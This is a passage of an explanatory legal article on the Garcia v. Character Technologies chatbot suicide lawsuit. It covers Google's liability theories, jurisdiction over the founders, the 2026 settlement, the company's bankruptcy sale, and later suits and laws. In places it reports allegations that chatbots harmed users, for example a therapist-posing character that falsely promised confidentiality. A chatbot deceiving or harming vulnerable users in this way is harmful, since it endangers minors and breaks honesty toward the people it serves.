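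Garcia alleged that the app had caused Sewell's death, but no court tried the question. On the motion to dismiss, the judge had to accept as true the allegation that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months and declined as a result. At trial, the defendants could have blamed his anxiety, his mood disorder and his trouble at school instead, and Garcia would presumably have replied that the app had caused much of this. On the product claims, she would also have had to link the death to a particular design defect.

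### Later cases and proposed laws

Other courts still disagree about whether online platforms are products. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the plaintiffs in *K.G.M.*, a California social media case, won on negligence, but their product claims never reached the jury because the court held that the platforms were not products. Other California courts have ruled differently on that question. The outcome in *K.G.M.* suggests that people suing chatbot companies could win without showing that a chatbot is a product if the court finds a duty of care.

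In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), California judge Stephen Murphy ordered in February 2026 that the state suits against OpenAI be coordinated. The title reflects the families' allegations, not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review places the coordinated suits in a growing group of cases, including Garcia's, that apply traditional product liability theories to large language models. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court in one of these cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, had not resolved duty, defect or causation at the time of publication, and courts had not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

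In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, let a related suit continue. It alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Seeborg ruled only that the suit's overlap with state cases did not justify stopping it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling left open whether ChatGPT is a product and whether OpenAI owed a duty of care.

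The companies are still contesting both points. In May 2026 Google asked a California court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026). This argument is stronger against claims about a chatbot's messages, which vary from user to user, than against claims about age checks or an interface that every user sees.

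The suits over the Florida State University shooting may test Judge Conway's reasoning more directly, because they are also before a federal court in Florida. Law360 reported that OpenAI argued in one of them in September 2026 that it had no duty to warn. In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida law governs, *McCain* should fit these cases more easily in one respect, since the victims were "others" rather than the chatbot's user. But OpenAI can also argue that the gunman's crime, not its chatbot, caused the deaths.

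New laws could make some of these arguments unnecessary. According to her lawyers' page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a suit filed against Google in November 2026 on behalf of a 13-year-old girl includes claims for design defect, negligence and violation of California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect that year. A New Jersey bill would classify chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to the headline of EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

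No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants Congress to create a duty to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. That duty is close to the one Judge Conway drew from *McCain*, but companies would also have to evaluate their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results.

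## Google, the founders and the end of the lawsuit

Character Technologies was the obvious defendant because it made and ran the app. Google and the founders were further removed, so Garcia needed separate legal theories to hold them responsible. Google also mattered because it could easily pay damages, whereas the startup, by Garcia's estimate, spent far more than it earned.

### Google as the maker of a component

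Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for a finished product if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, as a faulty brake in a car would. The maker can also be liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration makes the product defective. Google argued that Garcia had alleged neither, because no proprietary Google part had gone into Character.AI and Google had not helped to integrate one.

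In the May 2025 order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Conway agreed with Google that it had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the startup had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. The judge cited *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which brand-name drug companies had not supplied part of a generic drug just because its maker used the same label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the model was first built at Google, and the judge found those allegations sufficient.

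The judge thought Google's cloud computing deal with the startup supported the claim that Google had helped to build its models into the app, because Garcia alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's specialized chips. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its text.

The reasoning about integration is the weaker part. Renting out the chips that run a customer's model is not obviously the same as building a model into an app. For contrast, the judge cited *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a company had designed car seats with Saturn but had not taken a substantial part in integrating them into the cars. The dates also count against Garcia. Google made the cloud deal in May 2023, eight months after Character.AI launched and a month after Sewell downloaded it, so the app had evidently been a product without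 the deal. Garcia could have replied that Sewell used the app mostly after the deal.

Shazeer later swore that the model contained nothing proprietary from Google. The judge had said that almost exactly this situation would not be enough to support the component theory, so the theory would probably have failed if the evidence had confirmed his account.

### Google as an aider and abettor

Garcia's second theory was that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, which did not require Google to have made anything. She had to show that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google knew of it, and that Google gave substantial help. Google denied both knowing and helping, and said that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding and abetting. It also argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because strict liability does not depend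 on knowledge. Judge Conway rejected that argument in a footnote, reasoning that a manufacturer can be liable without knowing about a defect, but someone who helps the manufacturer may still know about it.

Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, so a defendant who merely overlooked warning signs is not liable for it. Judge Conway pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA, the model that Garcia alleged Character.AI was built from. She compared the case to *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), in which a bank's own investigators had examined a Ponzi schemer's accounts and quickly found unusual activity.

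The comparison is loose, because the bank's staff had looked at the fraudster's accounts, while Google's researchers had studied Google's own model. The researchers' general worries also do not amount to knowing that another company was distributing a dangerous app. At trial, Garcia would have wanted evidence of what Google knew about Character.AI, perhaps from the negotiations over the 2023 deal.

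The dispute over substantial help depended on how the court applied *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Court ruled for the companies, noting that the group had uploaded posts like any other user and that the recommendation algorithms had treated its posts like any others. Judge Conway distinguished Google's cloud services because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to the startup's needs. She also noted Garcia's allegations about how much Google had helped, for how long, and how close the two companies were.

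That is a real difference, but a tailored service can still be routine, since cloud providers often customize large contracts. The judge accepted that routine business services do not count as substantial help. The convertible note was a better argument for Garcia because it gave Google a stake in the startup's growth, whereas Twitter had no stake in the growth of the Islamic State. The 2024 licensing deal came too late to have contributed to Sewell's death.

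### Whether the founders belonged in a Florida court

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over a defendant, before it can decide a claim against them. Shazeer swore that he had never lived or done business in Florida. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the Constitution's due process clause gave the court power over the founders directly. She relied instead on the alter ego doctrine, under which the company's dealings in Florida would count as the founders' own if they and the company were really one.

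Florida courts rarely accept this argument, because people form companies to limit their liability. Garcia had to show that the founders controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form for fraud or another improper purpose, and that this misuse injured her.

Judge Conway found that allegations in Garcia's complaint "conceivably could support" an alter ego theory, although the complaint never used that term. Garcia alleged that the founders wrote much of the model's code, directed the staff, set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and later left behind "a shell of a company". The founders said their affidavits had not addressed the theory because they had not realized Garcia was relying on it. The judge therefore denied their motions without prejudice, gave Garcia time to gather evidence about jurisdiction, and let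 the founders file again after 90 days.

The judge left open whether the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, and she discussed the alter ego theory, not personal involvement. But *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, lists among the decision's takeaways that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction due to their personal involvement".

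Both founders renewed their motions in August 2025, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). *Character.AI cofounders fight 'alter-ego' theory in US lawsuit over teen's suicide* (Miller, 2025) reports that they pointed to the company's corporate formalities, more than 100 employees and independent investors. In his motion, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, Shazeer added that he had become a minority shareholder by March 2023. He also argued that even if he had formed the company to escape another company's safety rules, that would not be the kind of fraud or abuse that lets a court disregard the corporate form.

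His best argument was probably a technical one, that the alter ego theory applies only when the company itself is a resident of Florida. Character Technologies was a Delaware corporation based in California, and the rule Judge Conway had quoted from a Florida appeals court does refer to "the resident corporation".

Garcia replied in September 2025 that the company had never contested the court's power over it, and that this waiver extended to Shazeer as the company's alter ego. She also argued that a court can exercise power over a corporate officer who personally took part in the wrongdoing. This second argument would have avoided the question of whether the company was a sham, but it is hard to reconcile with her earlier concession that the court had no direct power over the founders.

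The court apparently never ruled on the motions. Law360's running list of its coverage, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, shows Garcia still arguing in early December 2025 that Shazeer should stay in the case, and the next entry is the settlement. A ruling for the founders would have decided only that Florida was the wrong place to sue them, not whether they were responsible for Sewell's death.

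### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, all the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to a mediated settlement. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case because of that notice. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to finalize the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. The terms are not on the public docket, so it is unclear how much the families received, which defendants paid and whether any of them promised changes.

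A dispute over lawyers' fees followed. On February 13, Law360 reported that an Orlando law firm had asked the court for a contingency fee, a share of the settlement money, and had complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless". Later that month, a judge ordered the firm to produce documents supporting its claims. Law360's list shows no outcome.

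Finalizing the settlement took nine months, partly because it covered many families. The fullest account is in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets as of October 25, 2026. The survey cites a notice from the plaintiff in a New York suit, who described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" between the same defendants and "numerous claimants". A California probate court approved the global settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved each individual settlement on October 11. Courts commonly review settlements made on behalf of children or estates to check that they are fair to people who cannot negotiate for themselves.

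According to Moen, Sewell's parents filed a notice on October 15 dismissing their suit with prejudice and stating that they had received all required court approvals. They can no longer bring the same claims against these defendants. A Texas suit by two other families ended the same way on October 21.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, the day after the referee's approvals and three days before the final dismissal. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself under a court's supervision. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). That wording does not show how much the lawsuits contributed.

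The company held an auction on December 1 and named two winners the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would get the app, its brand and its AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain of the company's legal claims. The two bids total about 2 percent of the price of the 2024 Google deal.

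As of December 5, the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, still had to approve the sale. A hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to close both deals around December 31.

State attorneys general have sought to influence what happens to users' conversations in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. In October, a coalition of 40 asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that their filing described a test in which a character posing as a therapist had promised to keep everything private. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew whether the company had any right to the data behind its models. *Character.ai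 sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions.

By late November the number of objecting attorneys general had grown to 42. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that they counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Smirks and Pangs was then offering $10 million. Its backers had formed it in Delaware only on November 13, and the judge made the company name them before letting the bid open the auction. They were Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) noted that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

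The company replied in its December 2 announcement that this was not a sale to a data buyer, since user information would transfer only so that people could keep using their accounts. It also said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That addresses the states' most serious complaint, provided the company can tell which accounts belong to minors. But the sale includes the models, which retain whatever they learned from minors' chats.

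The bankruptcy does not affect the dismissal, but it could affect the money the settled families receive. If Character Technologies still owed them some of it on October 12, they would generally have to wait with the other unsecured creditors, who often receive only part of what they are owed. In some circumstances, a bankrupt company can also recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed. Neither problem affects any share that Google agreed to pay, because Google is not bankrupt.

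People who have not settled are in a worse position. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private suits against the company, so they would have to submit claims against what remains of it. They also may not be able to sue the buyer over past harm. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. The new owner would still be liable for harm it causes by running the app. Claims against Google and the founders can generally continue, so the component-part and aiding-and-abetting theories are more valuable to later plaintiffs than they were to Garcia.

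### Other suits, the app's restrictions and new laws

Garcia's suit quickly became a model for others. In December 2024, two Texas families sued the same five defendants in the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). Its cover page carries the number of Garcia's Florida case, presumably because the lawyers drafted it from her complaint. Three more suits followed in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, the parents of a 13-year-old, brought one of the Colorado suits. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes one of the new complaints, which alleges that the programmers marketed an abusive product to children and "walked away a billion dollars richer".

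The same week, on September 16, 2025, Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee on crime. She asked Congress to preserve state product liability law, so that families could keep bringing suits like hers, and to stop companies from letting chatbots engage children with romantic or sensual messages. She also asked for age checks, safety testing, procedures for users in crisis, and a guarantee that companies could not use trade secrecy to withhold children's data from their parents. The first request was perhaps the most important for the litigation, since every surviving claim in her case rested on state law.

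In October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by November 25. The ban went much further than the pop-ups and warnings the company had introduced around the time Garcia sued. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, so the suit was at most one cause among several. The ban did not close minors' accounts, which is why so many were still at issue in the bankruptcy.

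Kentucky's attorney general also sued Character Technologies in January 2026, soon after the families' settlement, which did not bind the state. The bankruptcy does not necessarily stop such a case, because a state can usually keep enforcing its consumer protection laws against a bankrupt company, although it cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Other states have sued OpenAI. Moen counts a suit by Florida in June 2026 and suits by at least six more states on October 14. None of these had produced a ruling by late October.

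Two groups that have campaigned in support of Garcia's case credit her with broader effects. Tech Justice Law describes her suit and advocacy as the start of a reckoning in courts and legislatures, and the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes the case as having "paved the way for AI to be considered a product". That last claim goes beyond the ruling, which covered only defects in one app and came at an early stage of the lawsuit.

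The lawsuit's clearest link to legislation is California's companion chatbot law, which Garcia publicly supported, though the law does not mention her suit. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software, at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, so a family suing under the law does not have to prove that a chatbot is a product.
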